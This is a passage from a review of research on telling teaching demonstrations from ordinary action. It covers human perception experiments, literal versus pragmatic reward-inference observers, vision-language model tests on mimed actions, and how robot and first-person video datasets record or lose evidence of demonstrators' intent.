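The third study rules out a simple rule such as "detours and repeats mean communication," which would otherwise explain these results. Participants saw the same paths, but with borders on the screen that gave the walker a practical reason to take them. The average rating fell from 4.64 out of 7 to 2.99, with nearly the same drop in the replication. Since the movement was identical, people must have been considering whether anything else could explain it.

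Royka and colleagues built a computer model to answer the same question. It calculates how probable the path would be for each place the walker might be heading, then adds up the results. The lower the total, the less the path looks like ordinary walking. The model's scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.77. Compared with the model, people gave higher ratings to paths that doubled back on themselves and lower ratings to paths that started like a normal walk and only later became strange. The researchers take this to mean that people expect a message to become clear quickly.

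This model computes only one of the two probabilities in a likelihood ratio, the probability of a path given ordinary behavior. It does not model what a communicator would do. A detector built this way is an anomaly detector, so it would also flag someone who is lost.

The remaining studies used videos of a woman making hand movements, with her eyes out of view. In the original version of each movement, she did something practical, such as wiping her hands or moving her hair. In the altered versions, she made the movement where it could serve no purpose, repeated it three times, or did both. Royka and colleagues showed pairs of these videos to the Tsimane', a farming and foraging people in the Bolivian Amazon, and to people in the nearby town of San Borja and in the United States. Each pair contained a practical movement and an altered one, and participants said which was communicative, so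 guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

| Participants | Chose the displaced movement | Chose the repeated movement |
|---|---|---|
| 120 Tsimane' | 56% | 63% |
| 40 people in San Borja | 61% | 76% |
| 40 people in the US | 84% | 91% |

All three groups showed the same tendency, which is some evidence that it isn't a local convention. The Tsimane' effect is small, though, and Royka and colleagues caution that the groups may have understood the task differently or had different amounts of practice with such tests. A less direct question gave larger effects. When the woman's movement was both displaced and repeated, Tsimane' participants inferred that someone else was in the room 79 percent of the time, and US participants 95 percent. When she made the plain practical movement, Tsimane' participants answered that she was alone 68 percent of the time, and US participants 75 percent.

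The researchers filmed one demonstrator who kept pauses and abrupt changes of speed to a minimum, and another who moved naturally and didn't know that the study was about communication. Ratings did not differ significantly between them. Viewers evidently didn't need long, deliberate pauses, which matters for anyone who wants to detect teaching from pauses. The study didn't test whether such pauses help, since neither demonstrator was asked to make any.

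The larger problem, which Royka and colleagues acknowledge, is that these studies treated acting on the world and communicating as alternatives. In their example, someone moves a hammer up and down, and by doing so both hammers a nail and shows an onlooker how to use a hammer. Most teaching demonstrations also do both. The father teaching his daughter to tie her shoe also ties it, so a search for movements that accomplish nothing may miss most of his lesson.

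### When a practical purpose makes a message clearer

*Communicating through Acting* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues) compares two theories. According to the parallel theory, a practical goal and a message compete to explain a movement, so people see a message where the practical explanation fails. According to the envelope theory, recognizing the practical goal is part of recognizing the message. Suppose a friend who is driving with music on takes a phone call and twists an invisible knob in your direction. You understand that she wants the volume down only because you can see what twisting a knob would do.

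The researchers filmed an actress making 30 movements, such as drinking from a mug or twisting a puzzle cube. She made each movement three times: with the object in her hand, with the object untouched on the table within reach, and with no object. The movement stayed the same, and each clip lasted one second. Thirty undergraduates watched one version of each movement, rated how communicative it was from 1 to 7, and typed what they thought the woman was doing. The researchers then used a language model, trained on answers a person had already sorted, to check whether each description matched the intended action.

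| Scene | Average rating | Correctly named the action |
|---|---|---|
| Object in her hand | 4.23 | 98% |
| Object within reach but unused | 5.29 | 85% |
| No object | 3.87 | 42% |

The empty table scored lowest, though it should have scored highest if a missing practical goal were enough to make a movement seem communicative. Participants also gave ratings about 1.4 points higher when they had correctly identified the action. The movements themselves explained little, since a movement that seemed communicative with the object in hand was no more likely than any other to seem communicative in the other two scenes.

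These results favor the envelope theory, but part of the effect could come from the wording of the question. The researchers deliberately left "communicative" undefined, and some participants may have taken it to mean "easy to understand". That would explain the low ratings for the empty table, where most people couldn't say what the woman was doing. But nearly everyone understood what she was doing when she held the object, so this reading wouldn't explain why those ratings were a full point lower than when the object was untouched.

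The conflict with Royka and colleagues is probably smaller than it looks. They told their participants that the communicative movements were conventional gestures, like a wave, that the participants did not know, so a movement that looked meaningless could still have a meaning. Gong's participants were not told this, so they had to be able to work out a message before they could suppose that the woman was sending one.

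Both sets of results fit an observer who compares a practical explanation of a movement with a communicative one. Twisting the air beside a puzzle cube makes little practical sense, but it is a reasonable way to make someone think of twisting the cube. Twisting the air above an empty table makes just as little practical sense and also communicates poorly. A detector needs a model of what a teacher would do as well as one of ordinary behavior, because the lack of a practical explanation is not enough to show that a movement is meant to teach.

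Neither experiment tested teaching in which the demonstrator also does the task for real, which is the case that matters most for imitation data. In a cooking lesson, for example, the cook holds the knife and actually chops the onions. The clips in the first row of the table are similar, and their viewers were least in doubt about the practical goal, but the actress wasn't teaching anyone. We therefore can't infer from her rating of 4.23 how people would rate a real lesson.

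### Informing someone without wasting a step

A demonstrator can also inform people while doing her task as efficiently as possible. *Guiding Inference* (Royka, Török and Jara-Ettinger, 2023) gives the example of an employee whose boss has just told him off for slacking. Two hallways lead to the copy room, and one of them also leads to the break room. If he wants his boss to know that he is going to do work, he takes the hallway that doesn't lead to the break room, which takes no extra effort.

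In their first experiment, 80 people moved a figure around a grid containing rocks and three pieces of fruit, one of which was the target. Half only had to reach the target. The other half learned that later participants would watch the path one step at a time and try to guess the target as early as possible. Both groups took almost the same number of steps. Of the 640 paths, 604 were as short as possible, and the few longer ones from the signaling group looked like slips, such as going one square too far and turning back.

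The two groups still chose different paths. The researchers fed each efficient path to a model observer that updated its estimate of the target after every step. Early in the path, the model gave the right fruit a probability about 0.16 higher when the player was signaling, and this gap narrowed by about 0.02 with each step. By the end, players in both groups had revealed the target by reaching it.

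Any detector that measures wasted effort would fail here because it would score both groups at about zero, even though everyone in the signaling group reported trying to make the target easy to guess. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because there was no extra effort to detect. The evidence is in which of several equally short paths a person takes, so the detector has to compare that path with the other short ones and estimate what an onlooker would have concluded from each.

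People can pick up this kind of evidence to some extent. In Royka and colleagues' second experiment, 41 new participants watched 24 of the efficient paths and rated whether each came from someone signaling. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with how often each path had really come from the signaling group. This is closer to a measure of accuracy than anything in the dot or xylophone experiments, but it measures how well people sort paths, not how often they are right about a person. The researchers also note that some paths may have been made by only one person, which makes the true rate of signaling for those paths unreliable.

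The participants also knew in advance that some players were signaling. Viewers of factory footage aren't told this, and the researchers leave open whether people would suspect signaling in an efficient path without a hint.

### A computed observer on real trajectories

Ho and colleagues gave their uncertain observer the paths that people had taken in the grid games, with no information about which players were showing. It rated the "show" trajectories as more intentionally informative, by a small margin in the game with colored tiles (β = 0.09) and a larger one in the game with risky jumps (β = 0.17).

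Both differences were clearly above chance, and they become more useful when we average over everything one person did. The test statistics imply that people's averages differed between the groups by roughly 0.9 standard deviations in the tile game and 1.6 in the jumping game. If the averages are normally distributed, a cutoff halfway between the groups would put about two-thirds of people in the right group in the tile game and about four-fifths in the jumping game. The difference may have been larger in the jumping game because it had 16 rounds instead of 8 and because showing in it meant taking visible risks.

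These conditions favored the observer. It had the layout of the grid and a complete list of what the demonstrator might be trying to convey, and half of the people were teaching. It would have none of these advantages with footage from a factory or a house, and its margin would presumably shrink.

Ho and colleagues also showed the trajectories to human observers, but asked about the game rather than the player's intent. They told only some observers that the player was trying to communicate. In the tile game, this information raised the odds of a correct answer about a color by about 14 percent, while watching a "show" trajectory instead of a "do" one raised them by about half. In the jumping game, the information made no measurable difference, while "show" trajectories more than doubled the odds of a correct answer.

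This result is more likely due to the clarity of the "show" trajectories than to indifference about intent, since even someone taking them literally would learn most of the lesson. The word-learning experiments of *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action* suggest that people do care about intent. Listeners drew extra conclusions from a speaker's gestures only when the gestures were part of a deliberate act of communication. Some of the people who were not told that the player was teaching may also have guessed it. If either explanation is right, how well an observer learns a lesson is a poor test of whether he has recognized it as one.

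### Vision-language models

A company that wanted to label a million hours of video would probably use a vision-language model, which can answer written questions about images or video, rather than people. In *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?*, Cho, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models can name an action from the movement alone, a skill this labeling would need. They recorded two actors miming actions such as basketball shots and deadlifts, transferred the movements to animated characters, and placed the characters in front of different backgrounds.

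With a blank background and four answers to choose from, the best model identified the action correctly 52.3 percent of the time and people 99.6 percent. When they had to name the action without options, the same model scored 19.8 percent and people 89.5 percent. In that version, a matching background, such as a basketball court, raised the model's score to 51.2 percent and a misleading one lowered it to 12.8 percent, while people's scores barely changed.

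The models were small or are now several generations old (the best was Gemini 1.5 Flash), so their scores don't show what current models can do. Even with these models, three worked examples raised GPT-4o Mini's score on the multiple-choice version from 41.9 to 74.4 percent. The pattern of errors is more useful for deciding what to check in a newer model. On the blank background, Gemini's description of the movement was partly or completely wrong in 70 percent of cases. In another 13 percent, it described the movement correctly but misidentified what it represented. A model that relies on the background could label every clip from a cooking studio as a lesson and every clip from a home kitchen as a chore, regardless of what the cook does.

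Every animation in the benchmark was a mime, so it doesn't test whether a model can tell miming from real action, let alone teaching from ordinary behavior. Gong and colleagues have published clips that would come closer. Because their actress moves identically in all three scenes, a model that used only her movements should rate the three versions alike, while one that took the objects into account might reproduce the pattern in people's ratings. That would still only measure agreement with people, and measuring accuracy would require clips of demonstrators who were known to have been told either to do a task or to show how it is done.

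### What to record besides the movement

The borders in the dot study and the objects on Gong's table both changed people's judgments while the movement stayed fixed. A detector that receives only joint angles or hand positions cannot use either. It needs data on which objects were within reach, what was in the way, and which other routes or methods the demonstrator could have used. The surroundings may sometimes even carry the message themselves. *Expectation violations signal goals in novel human communication* mentions research in which the placement of a chair or a rope conveyed something to other people. A cook who lays out her ingredients in order before filming might be teaching in the same way, and a clip that starts when she picks up the knife would leave that out.

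Knowing whether anyone was there to learn also helps identify teaching, though an audience doesn't prove that teaching took place. People readily inferred a second person from a displaced, repeated movement. The reverse inference should also work, since an apparent wave in an empty room is more likely to be a stretch. A head camera points away from the wearer and may never film an onlooker, but the audio might record one.

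Repeated observation matters most when the demonstrator is efficient. In the first grid experiment of Ho and colleagues, ordinary players often took the revealing route too. So an observer who started from even odds would need to see a typical teacher choose a route about 22 times to become 95 percent sure that she was teaching. This estimate assumes that choices are independent and that everyone behaves like the average for their group. The observer would need far fewer choices to identify a teacher who always took the revealing route.

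The choices should also come from different situations, because someone who takes the same revealing hallway every morning may simply like its windows. Royka, Török and Jara-Ettinger ask whether people would start to suspect signaling if they saw someone repeatedly make her goal obvious across many contexts, but leave the question to future experiments. The answer is easier for a computed observer, because few habits or tastes would favor the revealing option in a hallway, on a lawn and at a workbench alike. This evidence is hard to collect from datasets that cut recordings into separate clips and drop the labels identifying which clips came from the same person.

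## Reward-learning experiments: the cost of assuming the wrong intent

A learner that can't tell whether a clip was meant to teach may mistake a teacher for someone who is simply acting, or the reverse. Milli and Dragan asked which mistake is worse, first with a proof that covers any task and then with recordings of people.

### A ranking in three steps

Let H0 be a person who is only acting and H1 a person who is teaching. Let R0 be the literal observer and R1 the pragmatic observer. U(H, R) is the payoff when person H demonstrates to observer R. It could be how often the observer identifies the right reward function, or how much reward a robot earns when it later acts on what it learned. The ranking is

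U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

and each inequality takes one line to prove:

1. U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0), because R1 is by definition the best response to a teacher.
2. U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0), because a teacher adapts her demonstrations to R0 and so does at least as well with it as someone who ignores it.
3. U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1), because R0 is by definition the best response to someone who is only acting.

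It follows that reading a teacher literally never pays less than reading an ordinary person as a teacher.

The proof assumes that the person and the observer share the payoff. If the demonstrator cared about something else, such as filling a weekly quota of video, an improvement for her might not help the observer. Steps 1 and 3 also require observers that respond perfectly, which in practice means knowing exactly how each kind of person behaves. The person, by contrast, can be clumsy or irrational, as long as her teaching leaves the literal observer no worse off than her ordinary behavior would. Even this weaker condition can fail if, for example, a literal observer takes the cook's conspicuous hand-washing as a sign that she likes washing.

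In the lawn example, two of the three inequalities become ties if observers are scored by how often they name the right rule. With even odds on the rule and a teacher with α = 4, both observers guess "forbidden" after a pavement path and "allowed" after a grass path, so they are right equally often, 98 percent of the time with the teacher and 70 percent with the ordinary walker. Assuming the wrong intent does harm only when the robot's actions depend on how confident it is. After an ordinary walker takes the pavement, there is still a 36 percent chance that the grass is allowed. The pragmatic observer puts that chance at 3 percent, so it might take a long detour around a lawn that was worth the risk of crossing.

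The ranking also gives a designer limited guidance, because the two mistakes it compares involve different people, and a designer chooses the observer but not the person. It favors the literal observer for a designer who cares only about the worst case, because the literal observer's worst payoff, U(H0, R0), is higher than the pragmatic observer's, U(H0, R1). But it doesn't show whether misreading a teacher lowers the payoff more than misreading an ordinary person does, compared with reading each of them correctly.

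### The test on recordings of people

Milli and Dragan ran both observers on the tile game recordings. Each observer started with equal probability on all eight reward functions, and its guess was the most probable one at the end of each trajectory, so random guessing would be right one time in eight.

With simulated demonstrators that followed the formulas, the pragmatic observer did better with teachers than the literal observer did. With real people, one part of the ranking held up. The pragmatic observer was significantly less accurate with ordinary players than the literal observer was with people asked to teach. But with the people asked to teach, the literal observer was slightly, though not significantly, more accurate than the pragmatic one. Pragmatic reading therefore brought no visible benefit, even for a designer who knew every player's instructions.

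This contradicts step 1, so the real teachers can't have behaved as the pragmatic observer expected. Milli and Dragan suspected that some of them were teaching only part of the time, or not at all. After all, the teaching model described only 70.0 percent of them better than the ordinary model did. (With about 30 people in the teaching group, the true share could be anywhere from about half to five-sixths.)

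They tested this suspicion with two simulations. In the first, 70 percent of the simulated teachers followed the teaching model and the rest just played. The pragmatic observer's accuracy dropped by ten percentage points, to 90 percent, while the literal observer's hardly changed.

The second simulation mixed the two models within each trajectory, with m again the chance that an action comes from the teaching model. The best value of m for the whole group was 0.5, and with everyone at that value the pragmatic observer was still right 97 percent of the time. But the best values for individuals were somewhat bimodal, so 0.5 describes many of them poorly. When Milli and Dragan gave each simulated teacher one of these individual values, accuracy again fell to 90 percent. The differences between people reduced accuracy more than the average amount of teaching did. One possible explanation is that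 someone who teaches half the time still conveys most of the intended information in every trajectory, while someone who never teaches gives the pragmatic observer only misleading evidence.

The suspicion therefore seems partly right, but it doesn't explain the whole result. In the simulations, a pragmatic observer with 90 percent accuracy would still have beaten the literal one, but it didn't do so with real people.

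### Why a better model of people did not help

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pragmatic observer by giving it the mixture model, which described the people asked to teach far better than either pure model did. The observer became no more accurate, which can happen because a model that predicts behavior better doesn't always lead to better inferences.

Even with m at 0.01 or 0.99, the mixture fit far better than either pure model. This would be expected if people occasionally took steps to which a pure model assigns almost no probability. Suppose the teaching model gives a step a probability of one in a million and the ordinary model gives it 20 percent. Adding 1 percent of the ordinary model makes the step about 2,000 times as probable, and a few such steps could account for most of the improvement in fit. But if the player pressed the wrong key, the step is about equally improbable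 under all eight reward functions, so predicting it better doesn't help identify which colors are safe. This is a guess about these data, but it would explain why the fit improved so much and the inference didn't.

Several other mismatches could explain the rest of the shortfall. Milli and Dragan reused the settings that Ho and colleagues had picked by eye in 2018, and a teacher model can produce realistic paths while still being wrong about how much each step reveals. Some people may have used gestures that the model lacks, like the zigzags in the other grid experiment. The players were also teaching a human partner, whereas the model's teacher imagines a literal observer. A player who expected her partner to infer more than her moves literally showed might have left out steps that the model would predict. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*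 (2025) cites evidence that a robot's success in learning from demonstration similarly depends largely on how accurately the teacher understands the way it learns.

Milli and Dragan did not test these possibilities. They preferred the literal observer mainly because it was more robust to the deviations, whatever they were.

A literal reading is still not safe in general. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases and compared an observer that knew the type of bias with one that always assumed the standard noisy actor. The wrong assumption harmed reward inference far more than the biases did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because she can't see as far as the other one, and the second observer concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good or better. A literal observer would make the same error with a short-sighted pedestrian,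 whether or not anyone was teaching.

Theory gives some reason to hope that better models of people will help. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows, much as Skalse and Abate do, that small, deliberately chosen errors in the model of a person can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But it also identifies conditions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Under those conditions, improving a model of teachers lowers the maximum error in the inferred reward. Not every improvement has to reduce the actual error, so the mixture model's failure is compatible with this result.

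*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives advice similar to Milli and Dragan's, but about which options the robot assumes the person had. Some wrong assumptions do much less harm than others, and the worst can lead the robot to infer the opposite of what the person wants. A designer who can't find out which options the person had may do well to choose an assumption that would do less harm if wrong.

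### What a lesson is worth to someone who doesn't know it is one

Step 2 of the proof, that a literal observer learns at least as much from a teacher as from anyone else, has the best experimental support. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho and colleagues trained a standard algorithm, maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning, on the tile-game recordings. The algorithm finds the rewards that make the recorded actions most probable, and it treats all the recordings as ordinary play. It allows a continuous range of rewards for each color, while the teaching model allows only "safe" and "dangerous". Overall, it recovered the true rewards more accurately from people who were showing than from people who were just playing.

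The researchers did not let the algorithm give any color a positive reward. This probably helped, because a literal observer might otherwise have taken a player's repeated visits to a safe color as a sign that the player liked it. The benefit of teaching to a literal learner may be smaller in tasks where nobody can rule out such preferences beforehand.

Experiment 1b in *Communication in Action*, which used the tile game, measured the benefit of a teaching demonstration separately from the benefit of knowing that the player was trying to teach. Ho and colleagues recruited four observers for each of 464 recorded rounds, half of them ordinary play, and told only two of the four that the player was trying to communicate. The observers judged whether each of the three colors was safe, and gained or lost 5 cents per answer.

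For observers who would otherwise be right 75 percent of the time, showing would raise accuracy to about 82 percent (a 1.5-fold rise in the odds of being right), and the information would raise it to about 77 percent (a 1.14-fold rise). The effect of the information is barely significant, and the true rise in the odds could be anything from almost none to about 1.3-fold. Showing and the information also each raised observers' confidence by 3 to 4 points on a 100-point scale.

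Some observers believed they were watching a lesson when the player was only playing. Milli and Dragan rank this mistake as the worst, but it did the observers no detectable harm. The benefit of the information did not differ significantly between the two kinds of recording (p = .52), though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small harm with ordinary play. The lawn example suggests one reason: the observers' pay depended on their guesses, and reading a demonstration pragmatically often changes how sure an observer is without changing the guess. Unlike a formula, people can also fall back on common sense when a supposed lesson looks nothing like one.

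Ho and colleagues report that their computed literal and pragmatic observers showed the same general pattern as people. This seems to conflict with Milli and Dragan, who used recordings of the same players, but the two papers scored the observers differently. Milli and Dragan counted how often the observer's top choice was right, while Ho and colleagues averaged the probability it gave to the right answer. In the lawn example, average probability favors the pragmatic observer even when the woman isn't teaching, with 0.69 for the true rule compared with the literal observer's 0.60. An observer that is right more often than not can raise its average just by being more confident. The average can't show whether that confidence is justified, which a robot needs to know when deciding whether to cross the grass.

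### Artificial teachers and learners

The most favorable results for combining teaching with pragmatic learning come from simulated robots, although "pragmatic" has a different meaning in that work. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) trained pairs of robot arms to arrange three blocks into any of 35 configurations. Unlike the naive teacher, the pedagogical teacher also earned a reward for movements that revealed its goal. In situations chosen to be ambiguous, its demonstrations for two different goals were indistinguishable 9 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the naive teacher.

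The learner had to infer the goal of each demonstration. A literal learner did this using its current policy. A pragmatic learner did the same, but also practiced on its own movements, earning a reward when it could infer its goals from them. Neither assumed anything about whether the teacher was trying to teach.

| Teacher and learner | Goals inferred, 100 demonstrations per goal | Goals reached, 100 per goal | Goals inferred, 1,000 per goal | Goals reached, 1,000 per goal |
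|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, literal | 31% | 50% | 75% | 93% |
| Naive, pragmatic | 61% | 85% | 76% | 97% |
| Pedagogical, literal | 50% | 63% | 80% | 95% |
| Pedagogical, pragmatic | 69% | 89% | 85% | 97% |

With few demonstrations, pragmatic learning helped more than pedagogical teaching, and it helped even with a naive teacher. In Milli and Dragan's ranking, a pragmatic observer paired with someone who isn't teaching comes last. These results don't refute that ranking, because the literal learner here was still in training and was not the best response to any demonstrator. The pragmatic learner had also received more training in inferring goals. Most of the differences shrank as the number of demonstrations grew.

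The teacher also told the learner whether each inferred goal was right, and the learner stored only the demonstrations it had interpreted correctly. This feedback removes much of the risk of reading too much into a movement, but it isn't available when training a robot on old kitchen footage.

Later research has given these agents better models of each other. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues suggested this as a next step because their teacher didn't adapt to the individual learner. *Utility-based Adaptive Teaching Strategies using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2023) describes an artificial teacher that uses a learner's past behavior to infer its goal and what it can perceive, then selects demonstrations to suit. On the learner's side, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac designed a robot that is pragmatic in Milli and Dragan's sense, so it takes the risk that the 2022 learners avoided. Their evidence comes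 from proofs and a simulated block-building task without human participants.

### How sure a learner should be

A designer who has to pick one observer needs to compare two differences. Let G be what pragmatic reading gains when the demonstrator is teaching, and L what it loses when she is only acting:

G = U(H1, R1) − U(H1, R0)

L = U(H0, R0) − U(H0, R1)

If p is the probability that she is teaching, pragmatic reading pays on average when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means

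p > L / (G + L)

When its assumptions hold, the ranking guarantees that neither G nor L is negative, but it doesn't determine which is larger. The payoffs in this table are made up, and both rows obey the ranking.

| Made-up case | Teaching, read pragmatically | Teaching, read literally | Acting, read literally | Acting, read pragmatically | Probability of teaching needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
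| Overconfidence is costly | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0 | More than 75% |
| Missing the lesson is costly | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 | More than 20% |

The first row might describe a robot that could damage something if it is wrongly sure of a rule, and the second a robot that gets only a few demonstrations and can easily undo its mistakes. If an estimated one in twenty of the recorded people is teaching, the designer should read the recordings literally in both cases. If the collection records raise that estimate to one in two, pragmatic reading is better in the second case, but literal reading is still better in the first.

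The block task of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac shows how the threshold can vary within a single task. The person and the robot each add one block to a partly built structure, earning a point for each correct block and losing one for each mistake. One shape needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. Someone who wants the second shape and isn't trying to signal anything is equally likely to start with either position. If she starts at the side, the pragmatic robot infers that she wants the first shape and builds that. The literal robot's inference ceiling, by contrast, can stop it from ever building the first shape.

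Let b be the probability that the person wants the first shape. Suppose b is below one-third and the robot knows its value. The paper doesn't compare the two mistakes, but its payoffs give G = 2b and L = 1 − 3b. When b is 0.1, the robot should be at least 78 percent sure that she is teaching before it reads her pragmatically. That threshold falls to 50 percent when b is 0.2 and 14 percent when b is 0.3. Pragmatic reading is therefore easiest to justify when the goal a literal robot would miss is fairly common.

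An uncertain observer weighs both readings for every trajectory, so it doesn't have to make this choice. With accurate models and the right prior, it does at least as well on average as either of the others. The threshold is more useful when someone has to apply one method to a whole dataset, or when the uncertain observer takes too much compute.

The value of p should be the probability that the demonstrator teaches in the way the model expects, which is lower than the probability that someone asked her to teach. Suppose 70 percent of people asked to teach fit the model, as in the tile game, and the rest behave like ordinary players. Then even a designer who is certain that the demonstrator was asked to teach can set p no higher than 0.70, which is not enough in the first made-up case.

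The rule also assumes that G is positive. In the tile game, G was zero or slightly negative for the people asked to teach, so no value of p would have justified using that model to read their demonstrations pragmatically. A designer should therefore measure G first, by running both observers on demonstrations from people who are known to have been teaching and whose goals are known.

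## Robot datasets: purpose-made demonstrations and recordings of everyday activity

To decide how to interpret a dataset, a designer needs to know roughly how many of the people in it were teaching. The most direct evidence would be a record of the instructions they received. Robot datasets usually describe what happened in each trajectory in some detail, but they contain much less information about why anyone made it.

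### What the records contain

DROID has better records than most robot datasets. Khazatsky and colleagues released about 76,000 successful trajectories from their 50 collectors, and roughly 16,000 more labeled "not successful". The failures help distinguish teaching from ordinary behavior, because a dataset of only successes makes its operators look more careful than they were, and careful work is easy to mistake for teaching.

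People who reuse the data often drop this evidence. The filtered version of DROID in *MolmoAct2* leaves out both failed attempts and pauses. The developers also redid the language annotations, so an instruction in their version may not be the one the collector was following.

Recordings of everyday work have similar gaps. *EGOWILD2DEX* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces EgoWild, 538.9 hours of first-person video from homes, supermarkets, factories, pharmacies and other real sites. The wearers planned and completed real tasks without a script, but they wore a virtual-reality headset and a tracker on each hand, so they almost certainly remained aware that they were recording. Lin and colleagues call them "operators" and "collectors" as well as people doing their ordinary tasks, and don't report what they were paid or what they knew about the purpose of the footage. Each clip has ten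 annotation fields, including the action, the object and the hand, but none records why the person acted.

The cleaning rules then remove much of the evidence that a test for teaching would use. Lin and colleagues discard a recording if less than half of it is usable. From the rest, they keep segments in which both hands are busy and drop those that a vision-language model labels as idling or inspecting. These rules would probably remove a segment in which a cook holds up a whisk for the viewer to see. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoStudy*, cut about 18,000 hours of raw video to about 1,850 with filters for complete actions and usable hand tracks.

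Such filters can change the share of teaching demonstrations in a dataset. Suppose 30 percent of the raw clips are teaching demonstrations, and a filter that removes clips with pauses keeps 40 percent of those and 80 percent of the others. Teaching demonstrations then make up only about 18 percent of the remaining clips, and they are harder to recognize as teaching because they have fewer pauses than the ones removed.

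*HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) lists the hours, acquisition method and coverage of 16 large collections, which range from DROID's 350 hours to a million hours of human activity gathered from the web. Of these details, the acquisition method is the closest to a record of intent. For example, one collection contains 100,405 hours from 14,228 workers wearing head-mounted glasses in factories, so it likely shows ordinary behavior. The acquisition method is much less informative for web video, since someone who uploads a first-person clip may well have filmed it to show other people how to do something.

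### Play

In some teleoperation datasets, the operator chooses the goals. *Learning Latent Plans from Play* (2019) describes an operator who pictures a state she would like to reach, such as a ball in a cup, and then brings it about out of curiosity. Such play is deliberate and self-directed, not random movement. *Learning to Play by Imitating Humans* (2020) describes an episode in which the operator of a simulated robot rolls a block to the right, opens and closes a drawer, rolls the block back, slides a door and presses a button.

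Play is probably the teleoperated data closest to ordinary behavior, because the operator has no assigned task and isn't trying to teach anything. A detector built on the grid experiments would tend to mistake it for teaching, because the operator returns to the block and undoes her own work, and revisits were fairly good evidence of teaching in the tile game.

Datasets described as "play" also differ in what they contain. *PlayPolicy* (2026) describes play as goal-free, which is nearly the opposite of the 2019 definition. It also uses a small amount of human play to train a policy that then collects more data by itself, and those later trajectories have no human intent behind them. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses "play" for a set of 344 tabletop tasks, each with about 30 human and 5 robot trajectories.

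### "In the wild" and "on task"

Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *In-N-On*, divide human data into two kinds. In-the-wild data is diverse and easy to collect, while on-task data shows people doing the tasks the robot will later do. They train a model first on more than 1,000 hours of in-the-wild data, then on just over 20 hours of on-task data, together with some robot demonstrations.

This split does not separate ordinary behavior from teaching, because people recorded much of the "in-the-wild" data specifically to train machines. Most of the in-the-wild hours come from EgoDex, a collection of more than 800 hours in which people wearing Apple's Vision Pro headset demonstrate 194 tabletop tasks. Another 100 hours or more are demonstrations on humanoid robots.

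The on-task data could be the more ordinary of the two. One of the tasks is assembling a burger, and Cai and colleagues suggest that fast-food workers could record it with wearable devices on the job, while making food for customers. A designer who treated "on-task" as a label for teaching could therefore mislabel both groups. The split measures how closely the data matches the robot's eventual work, which is useful for training but is a different variable from whether the person was teaching.

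### A classifier that recognizes the camera

Cai and colleagues also report a worrying result for anyone building an intent detector. They trained a small classifier on their model's internal features to tell whether an input came from a human or a robot. It was right 100 percent of the time on held-out data, even though they had converted all the movements to a common format.

An intent classifier trained across datasets could learn a similar shortcut. Suppose a researcher labels EgoDex "teaching" and EgoWild "ordinary". According to Lin and colleagues, the average EgoWild frame contains 34.78 separate foreground objects and the average EgoDex frame 4.51, and the wearer's head turns nearly four times as fast in EgoWild. A classifier could score very well by detecting clutter, and it would then label ordinary work at a tidy table "teaching".

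Cai and colleagues used adversarial training to fix their problem. They added a network trained to distinguish human from robot data, and trained the main model to produce features that make this difficult. Afterwards the small classifier's outputs clustered around 50 percent, about what guessing would produce. Success at a pouring task rose from 3 to 5 out of 20, which is too small a difference to mean much. The same method would not work for an intent classifier if each dataset contained only one kind of intent, because removing all information about the dataset would also remove the information about intent. The researcher needs examples of both kinds recorded with the same cameras in the same rooms, and should test the classifier on a dataset that was not used in its training.

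### What training on everyday activity has shown

The largest of these studies found that more first-person video keeps helping. Zheng and colleagues pretrained a model on 20,854 hours, mostly from shops, homes, workshops and similar places, plus 829 hours of EgoDex. Average task completion on a real robot rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. The error in predicting human hand movements fell along a nearly perfect curve:

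error = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln D

The paper defines D as hours, but that would make the error negative beyond about 3,000 hours, so D is presumably in thousands of hours. The study varied the amount of video but did not compare footage made for different purposes, so it can't show whether an hour of demonstration is more useful than an hour of recorded work.

Yuan and colleagues held the robot data fixed and raised the share of human data they used from 1 to 100 percent. After further training on robot demonstrations, success in a simulated kitchen rose from 38.3 to 43.8 percent for one type of model and from 39.6 to 45.4 percent for another. With 240 trials per model, either rise alone could be due to chance. But the error in predicting wrist position also fell fairly steadily, while the errors for wrist rotation and fingertips did not consistently improve. If this pattern holds generally, a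 policy is more likely to pick up a demonstrator's raised or sweeping arm movements than subtle changes in grip.

Ma and colleagues pretrained one model on 5,000 hours of human video and another on 5,000 hours of robot data, then trained both on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations. On tasks missing from that second stage, the error in predicting the robot's actions was 0.0204 after human video and 0.0254 after robot data. On familiar tasks the errors were closer, at 0.0067 and 0.0071. The paper also reports success rates of 92.5 percent with familiar objects and 90 percent with new ones, but these come from a comparison with a model that had neither kind of pretraining. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) does compare success rates after the two kinds of pretraining, and reports higher rates on the RoboTwin benchmark after human video than after robot data at every size tested from 500 to 5,000 hours.

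This doesn't show that recordings of ordinary behavior are better training data than teaching demonstrations. Human hands move faster than a teleoperated arm, so 100 hours of the human video contained about 45,000 trajectories, while the same amount of robot data contained about 8,000. The robot data also came from fewer kinds of places, and its operators may not have been trying to teach any more than the people in the videos were.

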